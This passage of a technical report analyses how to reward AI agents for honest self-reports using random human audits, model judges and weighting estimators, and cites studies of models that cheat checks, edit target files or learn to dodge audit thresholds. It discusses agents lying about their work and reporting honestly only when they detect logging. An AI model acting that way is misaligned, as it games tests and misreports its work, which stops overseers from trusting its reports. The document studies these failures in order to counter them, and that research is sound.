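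Giving unaudited reports zero reward treats them as true, so a lie still loses only 0.05 on average. If the audit rate is the same for all reports, the average update points in the right direction but is a twentieth of the right size. If the rate is 5% for admissions and 0.5% for denials, a false denial loses a tenth as much reward on average as a false admission, and the update's direction is wrong too.

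The judge's score measures how acceptable a report is to the judge, so it is a biased estimate of whether the report is true. More audits don't reduce this bias, because the reward doesn't use their results. A false report loses 0.70 in reward on average, but 150 of the 500 false reports receive as much reward as true ones. Training can shift the agent towards false reports of that kind, which raises the judge's error rate.

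The fourth treatment combines the judge's score with inverse-probability weighting. It gives every episode a reward, and the average reward is correct for both kinds of report.

### Weighting by the audit rate

Multiplying $r$ by $A$ shrinks the average reward by a factor of $p$, so dividing by $p$ restores it. For a given report, $r$ is fixed and only the audit draw is random:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{A\,r}{p}\right] = \frac{p \cdot r + (1-p)\cdot 0}{p} = r$$

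At an audit rate of 5%, each audited report represents 20 reports. Each of the 25 lies that audits find per day gets a reward of −20, and every other report gets 0. The daily total is −500, the same as full audits would have given.

This matches a penalty of 20 for a lie that an audit catches. If the agent gives up a reward of $c$ by admitting a shortfall, honesty now earns it more expected reward when $F > c$, instead of when $pF > c$.

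The average is right, but the noise is large. The variance of the weighted reward is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[r^2]}{p} - \mathbb{E}[r]^2 = \frac{0.05}{0.05} - 0.0025 \approx 1.0$$

compared with $0.05 \times 0.95 = 0.0475$ if every report were audited.

The reward scale matters here, although it made no difference under full audits. With a reward of 1 for a true report and 0 for a false one, the 475 honest reports in the audit sample would each get 20, and the variance would be 18.1. Subtracting a baseline afterwards does not remove this noise, because the random choice of reports to audit has already spread the rewards out. The developer should therefore score the most common outcome as 0 before weighting.

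### Adding the judge's score

Weighting alone gives a reward of 0 to all the unaudited reports, including those that look suspicious. The judge can provide a better first guess, and audits can then correct its errors:

$$\hat r = f + \frac{A}{p}(r - f)$$

An unaudited report gets the judge's score. If an audit result matches the judge's score, the correction is zero. If the judge accepted a report that the audit finds false, the reward is $0 + 20 \times (-1) = -20$. If the judge rejected a report that the audit finds true, the reward is $-1 + 20 \times 1 = 19$.

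To see that the average is right, consider one report again. Its target reward and the judge's score are fixed, and $A$ equals 1 with probability $p$:

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat r] = f + \frac{p}{p}(r - f) = r$$

The judge's score cancels, so the result holds however poor the judge is. For example, over one day the judge rejects 350 false reports and 50 true ones, for a total of −400. On average, audits find 7.5 of the 150 false reports it accepts, which adds −150, and 2.5 of the 50 true reports it rejects, which adds 50. The sum is −500, or −1 for each of the 500 false reports.

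Individual rewards are still often wrong. About 142 lies a day keep a reward of 0, and the seven or eight that audits find receive the combined penalty for all the day's lies.

For the variance, first hold the report fixed. The draw $A$ has variance $p(1-p)$, and $\hat r$ multiplies it by $(r-f)/p$, so

$$\text{Var}(\hat r \mid \text{report}) = \frac{(r-f)^2}{p^2}\,p(1-p) = \frac{1-p}{p}(r-f)^2$$

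The total variance is the variance of the averages for individual reports, which is $\text{Var}(r)$, plus the average of this extra noise:

$$\text{Var}(\hat r) = \text{Var}(r) + \frac{1-p}{p}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(r-f)^2\big]$$

With $p = 0.05$, the factor $(1-p)/p$ is 19. A judge that is wrong on 2% of reports gives a variance of $0.0475 + 19 \times 0.02 \approx 0.43$. Weighting alone would need about 1,160 audits a day, instead of 500, to reach the same variance.

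The policy gradient uses $\hat r$ in place of $r$. The average update stays the same if the baseline for a report does not depend on whether that report was drawn for audit. The mean over the other reports in the group meets this condition. Clipping large rewards or dividing by the group's standard deviation can bias the average update.

### How good the judge has to be

An error rate of 2% is optimistic. *SciIntBench* (2026), which tests whether language models comply with research integrity norms, compared two model judges with the majority view of three people on a sample of 1,000 responses. Where the judges gave valid judgments, GPT-5.5 agreed with the people 90.8% of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 agreed 91.5% of the time. The two judges agreed with each other on 96.3% of a much larger set. They probably share many of their errors, so a second judge can't replace an audit.

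Self-reports may be easier or harder to judge than research ethics, but if the judge is wrong on 9% of them, the variance is $0.0475 + 19 \times 0.09 \approx 1.76$, which is higher than with no judge. Calling every report true is wrong only 5% of the time, so a judge's raw verdicts help only if they are wrong less often than that. The judge has to be more accurate as training makes false reports rarer. For example, if only 1% of reports are false, a judge that is wrong on 2% adds noise.

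The developer can fix this by converting the judge's verdict into the probability that the report is false. If the judge is wrong on 9% of true reports and 9% of false ones, it rejects 1,310 reports a day, of which only 455 are false. A rejected report therefore has about a 35% chance of being false, and an accepted one about 0.5%. Setting $f$ to −0.35 for rejected reports and −0.005 for accepted ones reduces the variance from 1.76 to 0.70. The developer can estimate these two probabilities from past audits.

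| Reward | Variance | Standard error of one day's estimate of the share of false reports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every report audited | 0.0475 | 0.2 percentage points |
| Weighting alone | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Judge wrong on 2%, plus correction | 0.43 | 0.7 |
| Judge wrong on 9%, plus correction | 1.76 | 1.3 |
| The same judge with its verdicts turned into probabilities | 0.70 | 0.8 |

A bad judge makes the result less precise but does not bias it. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tests this for a related method that combines several judges with random human audits. In one test, all the judges were biased in the same direction. In another, the correlation between their errors rose from about 0.16 to 0.82, and in a third, they all failed together on about 8% of cases. The method's statistical guarantee held each time because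 it depends on the random audits, and the method still needed fewer human labels than the alternatives. In further tests with audit rates of 5%, 10% and 15%, the relative saving in labels was largest at the lower rates.

### Conditions on the audit draw

The proof requires the developer to give every episode an audit rate above zero. If auditors cannot open episodes that ran on a customer's private system, for example, $A$ is always 0 for those episodes. Their reward is then the judge's score, including its errors, and audits of other episodes cannot correct it.

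Ao and colleagues let the audit rate vary between episodes depending on the case, the judge's score and all earlier audits, as long as the rate stays above a fixed minimum and the developer records it. Each audited report then gets a weight of 1 divided by its audit rate. On average, this weighting also removes the reward for silence that can arise when the audit rate depends on the report.

The developer has to set and record the sampling rate before the draw. If an engineer picks 500 episodes because they look odd, nobody can work out afterwards what chance the others had of being picked. Findings from user complaints also have no known probability to divide by, though they can help improve the judge.

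Abandoned audits cause a less obvious bias. If auditors abandon a third of their audits of the longest episodes, the rate of completed audits for those episodes falls from 5% to 3.3%, but the training code still divides by 5%. Under weighting alone, lies about those episodes receive, on average, only two-thirds of the intended penalty.

The developer should draw the audit sample after the agent reports, and the agent must have no way to predict which episodes will be drawn. Suppose the developer draws first and switches on extra logging for the chosen episodes. An agent that detects the logging can report honestly in those episodes and lie in the rest. The audits would find no lies, and a developer relying on weighting alone would estimate the share of false reports at zero.

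The judge's score must not depend on which reports are drawn for audit either. Ao and colleagues prove that the developer can keep refitting the judge on earlier audits without introducing bias. But if the developer refit it on today's audits and then scored today's reports, the judge would tend to match the audit on the audited reports, so the corrections would shrink while its errors on the other reports remained.

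### How many audits the estimator saves

Ao and colleagues use the same estimator, written $F + (A/\pi)(Y - F)$ in their notation, to find the best of several AI systems when human checks are expensive. The first version of the paper reports savings of 70% to 90% in simulations. A later version, *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence*, adds a test on real customer queries to a bank. In that test, the saving comes from a different source.

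Four combinations of model and prompt classified 385 queries by what the customer wanted. With random sampling, it took 222 correct labels on average to find a combination within one percentage point of the best. Sampling only the 47 queries on which the four disagreed took 28, and a more adaptive rule took 24. Nearly all of the saving came from skipping the queries on which all four gave the same answer, because labels for those queries cannot change the ranking.

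In a separate test of the selection method built on the weighted estimator, none of 1,000 runs reached a decision within 2,000 rounds. That method must be confident about a winner before it stops, which training does not require, but the result suggests that weighted audits can be very noisy.

The saving from disagreement depends on using one label to grade several answers. An audit of one episode can't be used to grade reports on other episodes, because each episode has its own facts. But a developer could have the agent write eight reports on the same work and use a single audit finding to grade them all. If all eight make the same claims, they earn the same reward, so with a group baseline the audit cannot affect the update. Most audits could therefore go to work on which the reports disagree. Some would still have to cover unanimous reports, with a baseline from outside the group, because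 otherwise an agent that told the same lie in all eight reports would never be penalized.

### What a judge's record cannot reveal

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that studying the judge's scores, however closely, cannot in general replace audits. They study training in which an automatic verifier accepts or rejects each response, as the judge does with reports. An accepted error is a wrong response that the verifier accepts.

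The proof compares two possible worlds. In the running example, the judge accepts 9,600 reports a day, all of which are true in one world, while 150 are false in the other. Training starts from the same weights in both, with the same random numbers. The agent gets the same tasks and writes the same reports, the judge gives the same scores, and the update is the same. The next day therefore begins with identical weights, and so on for as long as training lasts. Everything the developer could log is identical, including the gradients and the probability of every output.

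A monitor that reads only this log must produce the same output in both worlds, so if it raises an alarm when there are lies, it also raises one when there are none.

Knowing that some accepted reports are false does not help either. Suppose we swap the true and false labels on the accepted reports in the second world. The log stays the same, but any guess about a given report is right in only one of the two worlds, and an update that makes false reports rarer in one makes true reports rarer in the other. Common safeguards such as penalizing the model for moving away from its starting point do not change this result, because the penalty is the same in both worlds.

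The theorem rules out a guarantee that holds whatever the truth is, but some judges may still work. A developer who knows something about the task can exclude some of the possible worlds, for example when a test log contradicts a report's claim that the tests passed. OpenAI's confessions became more accurate under a weak judge, which is compatible with the theorem, but the evidence of that improvement had to come from something other than the judge's scores.

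The harm from accepted errors depends partly on how common they are. In a small simulation by Moya and colleagues, training on the verifier's reward improved correctness throughout when 10% of accepted responses were wrong at the start. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell from the beginning. These thresholds are specific to the simulation. With the same 30% start and everything else held fixed, whether correctness fell at all depended on the features of the rejected responses.

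### Projected audit correction

Moya and colleagues then use audits to separate accepted errors from correct responses. Their method, projected audit correction, adds a second step to each training update:

1. The model writes a batch of responses, the verifier scores them, and the training algorithm computes its usual update.
2. Each accepted response gets an audit with probability $p$. An accepted error found this way counts as $1/p$ errors, and every other response counts as zero.
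3. The developer estimates two directions in the space of the model's weights. Moving along $\hat g$ makes acceptance more likely, and moving along $\hat h$ makes accepted errors more likely.
4. The developer removes from $\hat h$ the part that points along $\hat g$:

$$v = \hat h - \frac{\hat g \cdot \hat h}{\|\hat g\|^2}\,\hat g$$

5. The model takes the usual update and then a step against $v$, at least as long as the usual update.

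Step 4 uses a projection because moving directly against $\hat h$, which makes accepted errors rarer, can also make correct responses rarer. Both depend on the same weights. A step against $v$ leaves the overall acceptance rate unchanged, to a first approximation. Every accepted response is either correct or an accepted error, so when the step makes accepted errors less likely, it makes correct responses more likely by the same amount.

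The method is closely related to the judge-plus-correction estimator. If the verifier never rejects a correct response, using $\hat r$ as the reward moves the model along $\hat g - \hat h$, the direction that makes correct responses more likely. Projected audit correction uses the same audit information but adds the projection and its own step size.

The researchers tested it on Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model. The task was to convert six digits into a 12-digit answer by replacing each digit with a pair from a lookup table. The verifier checked only the last two digits of the answer. Every prompt also contained a hint in which only those two digits were correct, so copying the hint passed. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers trained the model on a mixture of correct answers, copied hints and answers that the verifier rejects. Each run then had 20 rounds of 16 responses. The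 results table gives averages over five runs on new prompts.

| Training | Accepted responses audited | Accepted | Correct | Accepted but wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before reinforcement learning | none | 69.5% | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| GRPO alone | none | 99.4% | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| With projected correction | all | 98.9% | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| With projected correction | a quarter | 99.5% | 95.2% | 4.4% |
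| With correction but no projection | all | 99.7% | 98.4% | 1.2% |
| With correction but no projection | a quarter | 99.5% | 96.1% | 3.4% |

GRPO alone produced a model whose responses passed almost every check but were almost never right. Adding audits reversed this, and auditing a quarter of the accepted responses took 72 audits per run, compared with 293 for auditing all of them.

The projection mattered less than the audits. With full auditing, correctness after five rounds reached 85.0% with the projection and 65.6% without it, but by the end the version without the projection was at least as good. A developer who already uses $\hat r$ as the reward therefore has little reason to expect the projection to make the agent more honest, although it may save some training time.

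### From a digit task to self-reports

The theorem about the judge's record applies directly to self-reports because it does not depend on what the responses are about. The experiment was much easier than the running example, mainly because errors were more common. At the start, 56% of accepted responses were wrong, so auditing a quarter of the responses was enough to find one or two errors in a round of 16. In the running example, only 1.6% of accepted reports are false and 5% of reports are audited, so audits would catch a lie that the judge had missed in about one of every 80 rounds of that size. The developer would need to base each update on thousands of reports, and even a full day's 10,000 reports would yield only seven or eight such lies.

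The length of the correction step becomes a problem when errors are this rare. A single audited lie triggers a step at least as long as the usual update, and the step's direction depends on the details of that one report. Using $\hat r$ as the reward avoids this fixed length, though a single reward of −20 still has a strong effect on the update.

The errors in the digit task also had an obvious common source, copying the hint, so training that discourages copying on a few prompts probably discourages it on the rest. But false reports about coding work take many forms, such as claiming to have run a test that never ran or to have added a tooltip that is missing, and penalizing one kind may do little about another.

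Moya and colleagues also assume that the verifier never rejects a correct response, and they audit only accepted ones. A judge of self-reports does reject honest reports, 50 a day in the running example. If the developer audits only accepted reports, those 50 keep their penalty, and the agent learns to avoid whatever honest wording the judge rejects. Audits of self-reports therefore have to cover rejected reports as well.

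## Choose the audit rate and the size of the penalty

Under inverse-probability weighting, the audit rate also sets the size of the penalty. When an audit exposes a lie, the agent loses 20 units of reward at an audit rate of 5% and 50 at a rate of 2%, so a lie lowers its reward by 1 on average in both cases. Because audits are expensive, developers may be tempted to run very few and rely on the larger penalty to keep the average the same.

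### Becker's argument and noisy updates

The economic case for rare audits comes from the study of crime. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from anything else they could do. If the probability of conviction $p$ falls and the fine $F$ rises so that $pF$ stays the same, the deterrent is unchanged for an offender who cares only about the average outcome. Catching people costs money, so the cheapest way to deter such offenders in Becker's model is to combine a conviction rate close to zero with an enormous fine. A rare large fine deters people who dislike risk even more. Raising the probability of conviction deters more than raising the fine proportionally only if offenders like risk.

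The average policy-gradient update is risk-neutral in the same sense. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves this for audits under GRPO, provided the training code subtracts the group's mean reward but does not divide by the standard deviation. The average gradient then depends on the audit rate only through the product of that rate and the reward an audit takes away.

But training applies noisy updates one at a time, not the average update. After each one, it collects new reports from the changed model, so a bad update affects all later training. Many training setups also clip the gradient, which means they shorten any update that exceeds a set length. When a huge penalty triggers clipping, the penalty has less effect, and so does every other report in that update.

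For a single lie, the fine is $F$ with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, so its variance is $p(1-p)F^2$. With $pF = 1$, this equals $(1-p)/p$. The table applies this to the 500 false reports a day in the running example. The last column assumes each update uses 512 reports.

| Audit rate | Fine | Audits a day | Lies fined a day | Variance of the fine | Updates that contain no fine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
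| 2% | 50 | 200 | 10 | 49 | 60% |
| 5% | 20 | 500 | 25 | 19 | 28% |
| 20% | 5 | 2,000 | 100 | 4 | 0.6% |

At a 2% rate, most updates give no sign that lying costs anything, and the rest contain a fine of 50 or more.

### A test with equal expected fines

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) tested Becker's prediction in *Rent-Seeking Language Models* by training a 1.7-billion-parameter chat model on the scores of a reward model, an automatic scorer of about the same size. The average score of two larger, 8-billion-parameter reward models served as the true score. The chat model's reward for an answer was the small reward model's score unless the answer was audited. In that case, the reward was the true score minus $F$ times the amount by which the small reward model had overrated the answer beyond a tolerance.

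Each run had 600 updates of 512 answers each. The researchers compared three combinations of $p$ and $F$ with $pF = 1$ and repeated each with three random seeds. Because audits feed the true score into training, that score is no longer a neutral test of the result. Two judges from an unrelated model family therefore compared each final model's answers with the starting model's on 300 prompts, with each pair shown in both orders. The win rate is the share of prompts on which they preferred the final model.

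| Condition | Audit rate | $F$ | Win rate | Unbacked share of the score gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No audits | 0 | none | 0.666 | 0.41 |
| True score but no fine | 5% | 0 | 0.680 | 0.37 |
| Rare, severe | 2% | 50 | 0.672 | 0.20 |
| Intermediate | 5% | 20 | 0.709 | 0.21 |
| Frequent, mild | 20% | 5 | 0.714 | 0.11 |
| True score for every answer | 100% | 0 | 0.757 | −0.26 |

The last column shows how much more the small model's score rose than the true score did. It is negative when the true score rose more.

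The win rate increased by 0.039 for each tenfold rise in the audit rate (95% interval 0.016 to 0.065), and the figure was nearly the same for each judge alone. Most of the increase came between 2% and 5%. Raising the rate from 5% to 20% added only 0.005, well within the variation between seeds.

Wang and colleagues attribute part of the effect to noise. Their training algorithm did not divide advantages by the group's standard deviation, so a few fined answers dominated each update when the audit rate was 2%. The most negative advantage was −28.7 at that rate, −7.5 at 20% and −1.3 without audits.

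However, the audit rate also changed the share of rewards that were true scores, which was 2% in one condition and 20% in another. Better rewards could raise the win rate without any deterrence, so the researchers included a condition with audits but no fine to check for this. Its win rate was 0.014 higher than with no audits, and adding the fine at the same audit rate brought the gain to 0.043. The researchers conclude that deterrence drives most of the effect.

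That is a fair reading at 5%, but they did not run the no-fine condition at 2% or 20%. If the gain from true scores were proportional to the audit rate, it would be about 0.006 at 2% and 0.056 at 20%, enough to explain the whole improvement at both rates. Assuming proportional growth probably overestimates the gain, because using the true score for every answer gained only 0.091. But a straight line between the measurements at 5% and 100% still gives 0.026 at 20%, more than half of the 0.048 observed. We therefore can't tell from this experiment how much of the benefit of frequent audits comes from less noise.

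Weighted rewards don't have this problem, because their average is the same at every audit rate.

### What the noise damages

Li and colleagues provide cleaner evidence that noise matters. They studied models that cheat on programming and arithmetic tasks, where a quick check passes some wrong answers that a stronger check catches. In the arithmetic task, a 3-billion-parameter model could pass by changing the target number in its own solution file. One method audited random groups of answers and scaled up the resulting changes in advantage, so that its update on a given batch would, on average, equal the update from a full audit.

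Both methods nearly eliminated cheating, but random audits produced worse models. On new problems, fully audited models were within about two percentage points of the best budgeted method, over three seeds. Models trained with random audits were 8.0 to 11.5 points behind it. Since the two methods' updates are the same on average, the researchers attribute the loss to randomness and to how the audits were allocated. They have not identified which part of the randomness causes the loss.

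Wang and colleagues' results fit this pattern. Rare severe fines and intermediate ones cut the unbacked share of the score gain to similar levels (0.20 and 0.21), but the rare severe ones barely improved the answers overall. Becker's prediction may therefore hold roughly for the behaviour that the fine targets, while the noise harms everything else the model does. Fining only the words of a self-report could therefore still harm the work, because the same weights produce both.

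### Random or targeted audits

A developer could also reduce the number of audits by choosing carefully what to audit. Wang and colleagues tried auditing an answer whenever the reward model scored it much higher than a second reward model from another family did. They set the threshold for this gap so that they would audit 5% of the starting model's answers.

The targeted runs reached a win rate of 0.731, but they used more audits. As training changed the model, the two reward models disagreed more often and the audit rate rose from 5% to 8.2%. The gain per thousand audits was 0.0026 with targeting, 0.0028 with random audits at 5%, and only about 0.0008 with random audits at 20%. In this experiment, the gain per audit therefore depended more on the number of audits than on targeting.

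With a fixed threshold, the policy could also learn to avoid audits, which should make its outputs gather just below the threshold. The researchers found 3.7% more outputs there than a smooth curve predicted, compared with 0.1% more under random audits, which have no threshold. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.2% to 7.6%, so the difference could be due to chance. Any avoidance was also too small to stop the audit rate from rising.

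Li and colleagues found that targeted audits work much better than random ones. Their rule audits the groups in which the fewest answers pass the initial check, because cheating earns the largest advantage there. In a group of 16, a passing answer has an advantage of 3.75 if it is the only one and 0.56 if twelve pass. When the rule could audit up to a third of the passing answers, it reduced cheating on programming problems to almost zero in all three seeds. Auditing random groups took about twice as many audits and still left cheating at 36% to 52% of answers.

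However, the fine in the random condition was too small. Cheating raised an answer's reward from 0.5 to 3.5, a gain of 3, and an audit that caught it lowered the reward to −2.5, a loss of 6. A third of the passing answers were audited at random, so the expected loss was only 2. This is less than the gain, so cheating should continue under the honesty condition. In the arithmetic task, the researchers scaled the fine up to match the audit rate, and random audits then brought cheating below 1% too. Their result is good evidence for targeting audits when the fine has to stay small, but much weaker evidence when the developer can scale it up.

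Targeting audits by the number of passes can let cheating spread to the groups audited last, those in which most answers passed. This happened in runs where a caught cheat earned the same reward as an honest failure. The share of cheating in groups with at least 12 passes out of 16 rose from about half to over 80%.

For self-reports, the same rule would favour groups in which the judge accepts only a few reports. The judge in the running example accepts 96% of reports, so if its decisions were independent, it would accept every report in about 72% of groups of eight. The audits would run out before any of these groups were checked, and no weight can correct for an audit rate of zero. The developer could spread 250 of the 500 daily audits over all reports and use the other 250 on groups where the judge's verdicts are mixed. Every report would then have an audit rate of at least 2.5%, which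 keeps the weights at or below 40.

### Limiting the noise

#### Capping the weights

The simplest way to prevent extreme rewards is to cap the weight. With an audit rate of 5% and a cap of 10, a lie caught in an audit receives a penalty of 10 instead of 20. The variance of the penalty falls from 19 to 4.75, but its average also falls, from 1 to 0.5.

With the judge's score $f$ in the estimator, a cap of $M$ below $1/p$ makes the average reward

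$$\mathbb{E}[\hat r] = f + pM(r - f)$$

which is a mixture of the judge's score and the truth. Here $pM = 0.5$, so a lie that the judge accepts loses 0.5 on average instead of 1, and an honest report that the judge rejects loses 0.5 instead of nothing. The cap brings back half of the judge's bias.

Unequal audit rates make this worse. If the developer audits 5% of admissions and 0.5% of denials, and caps the weights at 20, a false admission still loses 1 on average, but a false denial loses only 0.1. Raising the lowest audit rate also limits the weights, without adding bias.

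#### Changing the baseline

A baseline can do little about a reward that is 20 below all the others, but the choice of baseline affects the other reports in the group. If the baseline is the mean reward of the other seven reports, one caught lie gives every report without a fine an advantage of about +2.9, including any undetected lie. A running average from earlier days would give those reports about +0.05. Neither baseline adds bias, but the running average cannot adjust for the difficulty of the task.

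#### Using larger training batches

Averaging over more reports reduces noise without adding bias. The amount of noise depends on how many lies the audits catch. If they catch $n$ on average, the total penalty varies by roughly $1/\sqrt{n}$ of its size. Audits catch about 25 lies in a full day's reports, so the total varies by about 20%. To reduce this to 10%, the developer would need 100 caught lies, or four days of reports for each update.

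The developer could instead train on 2,500 reports a day and use the 500 audits to check 20% of them. The audits would still catch about 25 lies, and the total penalty would still vary by about 20%. The only improvement is that each penalty would be 5 instead of 20, which helps if the training code clips large gradients.

The batch has to grow as training makes false reports rarer. If only 1% of reports are false, the same 500 daily audits catch about five of them, so the total penalty varies by about 45%.

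### Why standard GRPO cancels the size of the fine

Standard GRPO limits extreme advantages by dividing every advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This works badly with weighted audits. For example, if one report in a group of eight is audited and receives a penalty of 20, while the others have a reward of 0, the mean reward is −2.5 and the standard deviation is 7.07.

| | Fined report | Each of the other seven |
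| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward | −20 | 0 |
| Minus the group's mean | −17.5 | +2.5 |
| Divided by the standard deviation | −2.47 | +0.35 |

With a fine of 1 instead of 20, the mean is −0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.354, but the final advantages are still −2.47 and +0.35, so the update does not change. Li and colleagues prove that, whatever the rewards, no advantage in a group of $K$ can exceed $(K-1)/\sqrt{K}$ in absolute value, which is 2.47 for eight reports.

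The weight of 20 was meant to compensate for the 19 in 20 lies that are not audited, but the division cancels it. If a lie otherwise earns the same reward as an honest report, its average advantage in such a group is $0.05 \times (-2.47) \approx -0.12$. This still discourages lying, but it is only a twentieth of what full audits would give.

If an undetected lie earns even slightly more than an honest report, the direction can reverse. Suppose that one report in the group is a false denial, that it earns 0.1 more than the seven honest ones, and that audits happen at random. In 95% of cases no audit catches the lie, and its advantage is +2.47, because the division magnifies a lead of 0.1 as much as any other. In the remaining 5% it is −2.47. The average is

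$$0.95 \times 2.47 - 0.05 \times 2.47 \approx +2.2$$

so training encourages the lie however large the fine is. Only an audit rate above 50% would reverse this. Without the division, the same lie has an average advantage of $\tfrac{7}{8}(0.1 - 1) \approx -0.79$, and training discourages it.

This also happened in practice. On the arithmetic task, random weighted audits left cheating at 19% of answers with the division and 0.8% without it, in one run each. On the programming problems, where training always used the division, increasing the penalty worked less well than auditing more answers. Targeted audits of 10% of the passing answers left cheating above 40%. Raising the penalty from 6 to 15 suppressed cheating for a while, but it returned, reaching 10% by the end of the run and 45% soon after training resumed. Auditing 20% with the original penalty kept cheating below 0.3% in both seeds.

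A developer who uses weighted audit rewards should therefore subtract the group's mean and divide by the same constant for every group. If they must keep dividing by the standard deviation, they can audit whole groups and apply the weight after the division, as in the method that matched full audits on average. The advantage of the lie in the table would then be $20 \times (-2.47) \approx -49$. This corrects the average but brings back the noise.

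### How large the expected fine should be

Taking away the gain from a lie may not stop the model from lying. Li and colleagues ran full audits in which a caught cheat earned the same reward as an honest failure. Across three seeds, between 1.4% and 21% of answers were still cheats at the end. When a caught cheat earned less than an honest failure, cheating disappeared in all three. With equal rewards, if every passing answer in a group is a cheat and the rest are honest failures, all the answers earn the same reward and the model learns nothing from that group. So in self-reports, a caught lie has to earn less than an honest admission of the same shortfall.

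A larger penalty than necessary adds noise to the reward. At a 5% audit rate, lowering the penalty from 20 to 8 reduces its variance from 19 to about 3. The expected penalty is then 0.4, which is enough to deter a false denial if the agent gains less than 0.4 from it. Rewarding the report separately from the work keeps that gain small, which allows a smaller and less noisy penalty.

No single expected fine suits every lie. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) analyses people who can fake the information that a classifier uses to judge them. It shows that a uniform audit rate $p$ deters only those who would lose at least $D/p$ when caught, where $D$ is the gain from faking. Deterring everyone is optimal only if audits cost nothing. For an agent, the equivalent of a person who isn't deterred is a subtle lie that audits often miss. A developer with a fixed budget may do better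 by making audits more thorough for reports where such lies are likely than by raising the fine for every report.

### When the audit rate depends on what audits find

So far the audit rate has been fixed. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) considers an auditor that is also a model in training. The auditor gains reward for each fault it finds and loses some for each audit, so a larger penalty for the agent can weaken the auditor's incentive to look by leaving fewer faults to find.

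Suppose, in the running example, that an auditor gains 1 for each lie it finds and loses 0.05 for each audit. Auditing is then worthwhile only while more than 5% of reports are false. By the honesty condition, a false denial that gains the agent 1 stops being worthwhile once the audit rate exceeds $1/F$. The two incentives balance when 5% of reports are false and the audit rate is $1/F$. Doubling $F$ from 20 to 40 halves the audit rate at that point, from 5% to 2.5%, but leaves the share of false reports at 5%. The paper also shows that this balance is generally not stable, so training may not settle there.

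Agarwal and colleagues change the rewards during training. In their experiment, one 7-billion-parameter model wrote programs or declined to answer, another looked for bugs, and a controller chose among eight sets of rewards according to recent results. Wrong programs fell from 62% to 29% of all samples, but stayed near 60% in the two versions with fixed rewards. Each version had only one training run. On a separate set of 400 problems, the adaptive version again submitted fewer wrong programs than a version with a fixed right-or-wrong reward, but it declined more often and solved fewer problems.

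People who manage an audit budget can create the same problem without any training if they spend less on audits after a month with few lies. The low rate of lying may depend on the audits, and when lies are rare, each update already contains few fines. If the developer cuts the audit rate from 5% to 2% when 1% of reports are false, audits will catch only two lies a day, each with a fine of 50.

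## Divide a verdict on a whole batch among its episodes

Auditors can check some of the agent's work only in audit batches, such as the twenty code changes in one software release. In the running example, 10,000 episodes a day make 500 audit batches of 20. Let $n$ be the number of episodes in an audit batch and, from here on, let $q$ be the share of reports that are false.

The verdict may be a count ("2 of these 20 reports were false"), an average score, or only pass or fail. A count gives the developer the sum of the target rewards, $S = r_1 + \dots + r_n$, which is −2 in this case. Multiplying an average score by $n$ gives the same sum, and this also works when rewards are graded instead of 0 or −1. Rounding can make the sum inaccurate, though, because one false report in 20 moves the average by 0.05, which may disappear if the auditors round to one decimal place. A pass-or-fail verdict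 shows only whether the batch contained any false reports.

### Give every episode the batch total

The simplest way to handle a count is to give all $n$ episodes the total $S$. The average update is then correct, even though an honest report that shares a batch with two false ones gets −2, the same as they do.

To see why, let $u_i$ be the direction that makes report $i$ more likely, $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z_i \mid x_i, w_i)$. The update from episode $i$ splits into its own reward and everyone else's:

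$$S\,u_i = r_i u_i + \sum_{j \neq i} r_j u_i$$

The average of $u_i$ is zero, which is also why a baseline does no harm. If the other rewards don't depend on what report $i$ says, the average of $r_j u_i$ is the average of $r_j$ times the average of $u_i$, which is also zero. Only the first term is left:

$$\mathbb{E}[S\,u_i] = \mathbb{E}[r_i u_i]$$

In the running example, the other 19 reports in a batch add −0.95 on average to each report's reward. A true report therefore gets −0.95 on average and a false one gets −1.95. The difference is 1, the same as if auditors had checked each episode separately.

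A batch-level verdict gives each episode a noisier reward than an individual audit would. One reward has variance $v = q(1-q) = 0.0475$, and a sum of $n = 20$ independent rewards has variance $20 \times 0.0475 = 0.95$, which is $n$ times as large.

With a baseline $b$ equal to the average total, the updates from a whole batch add up to $(S - b)(u_1 + \dots + u_n)$. Along a given direction in weight space, let $g$ be the average of $r_i u_i$ and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of $u_i$.

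| | Average update | Noise (standard deviation) | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One episode audited alone | $g$ | $\sqrt{v}\,\sigma$ | $g/(\sqrt{v}\,\sigma)$ |
| A batch of $n$ with a count | $ng$ | $\sqrt{nv}\cdot\sqrt{n}\,\sigma = n\sqrt{v}\,\sigma$ | $g/(\sqrt{v}\,\sigma)$ |

The ratios are the same, at least when the noise is much larger than the average update, as it nearly always is. A count for 20 episodes carries about as much information about the gradient as an audit of one episode. The 500 daily counts in the running example cover all 10,000 reports but are worth only about 500 individual audits. This matches the result for a random sample, where auditing 5% of reports and weighting them by 20 gave a variance of 1.0. Counts are therefore worth collecting if a batch check costs less than auditing one episode, or if nobody can audit the episodes individually.

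Research on learning from label proportions has found the same limit. In that problem, a model must learn to label individual examples when it is given only the share of positive labels in each group, or "bag". Much of the recent interest comes from online advertising, where privacy rules let advertisers see how many purchases followed a campaign but not who made them. In *Nearly Optimal Sample Complexity for Learning with Label Proportions*, Busa-Fekete, Dick and colleagues (2025) show that accuracy depends on the number of bags and hardly at all on the number of examples in them. They also prove that on some simple problems no algorithm can do better. So in general, no method can extract 20 reports' worth of information from a single count.

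#### Where the baseline comes from

The $n$-fold figure assumes a good baseline. With a reward of 1 for a true report, 0 for a false one and no baseline, every episode would get a reward near 19. The average squared reward would be 362 instead of 0.95, so the updates would be about 380 times as noisy. The same problem affects some older methods for learning from label proportions. In a simulation by Busa-Fekete and colleagues, two older estimators grew noisier in proportion to the bag size. Their method subtracts the averages first, and its variance stayed near 0.034, rising only to 0.055 for bags of 256.

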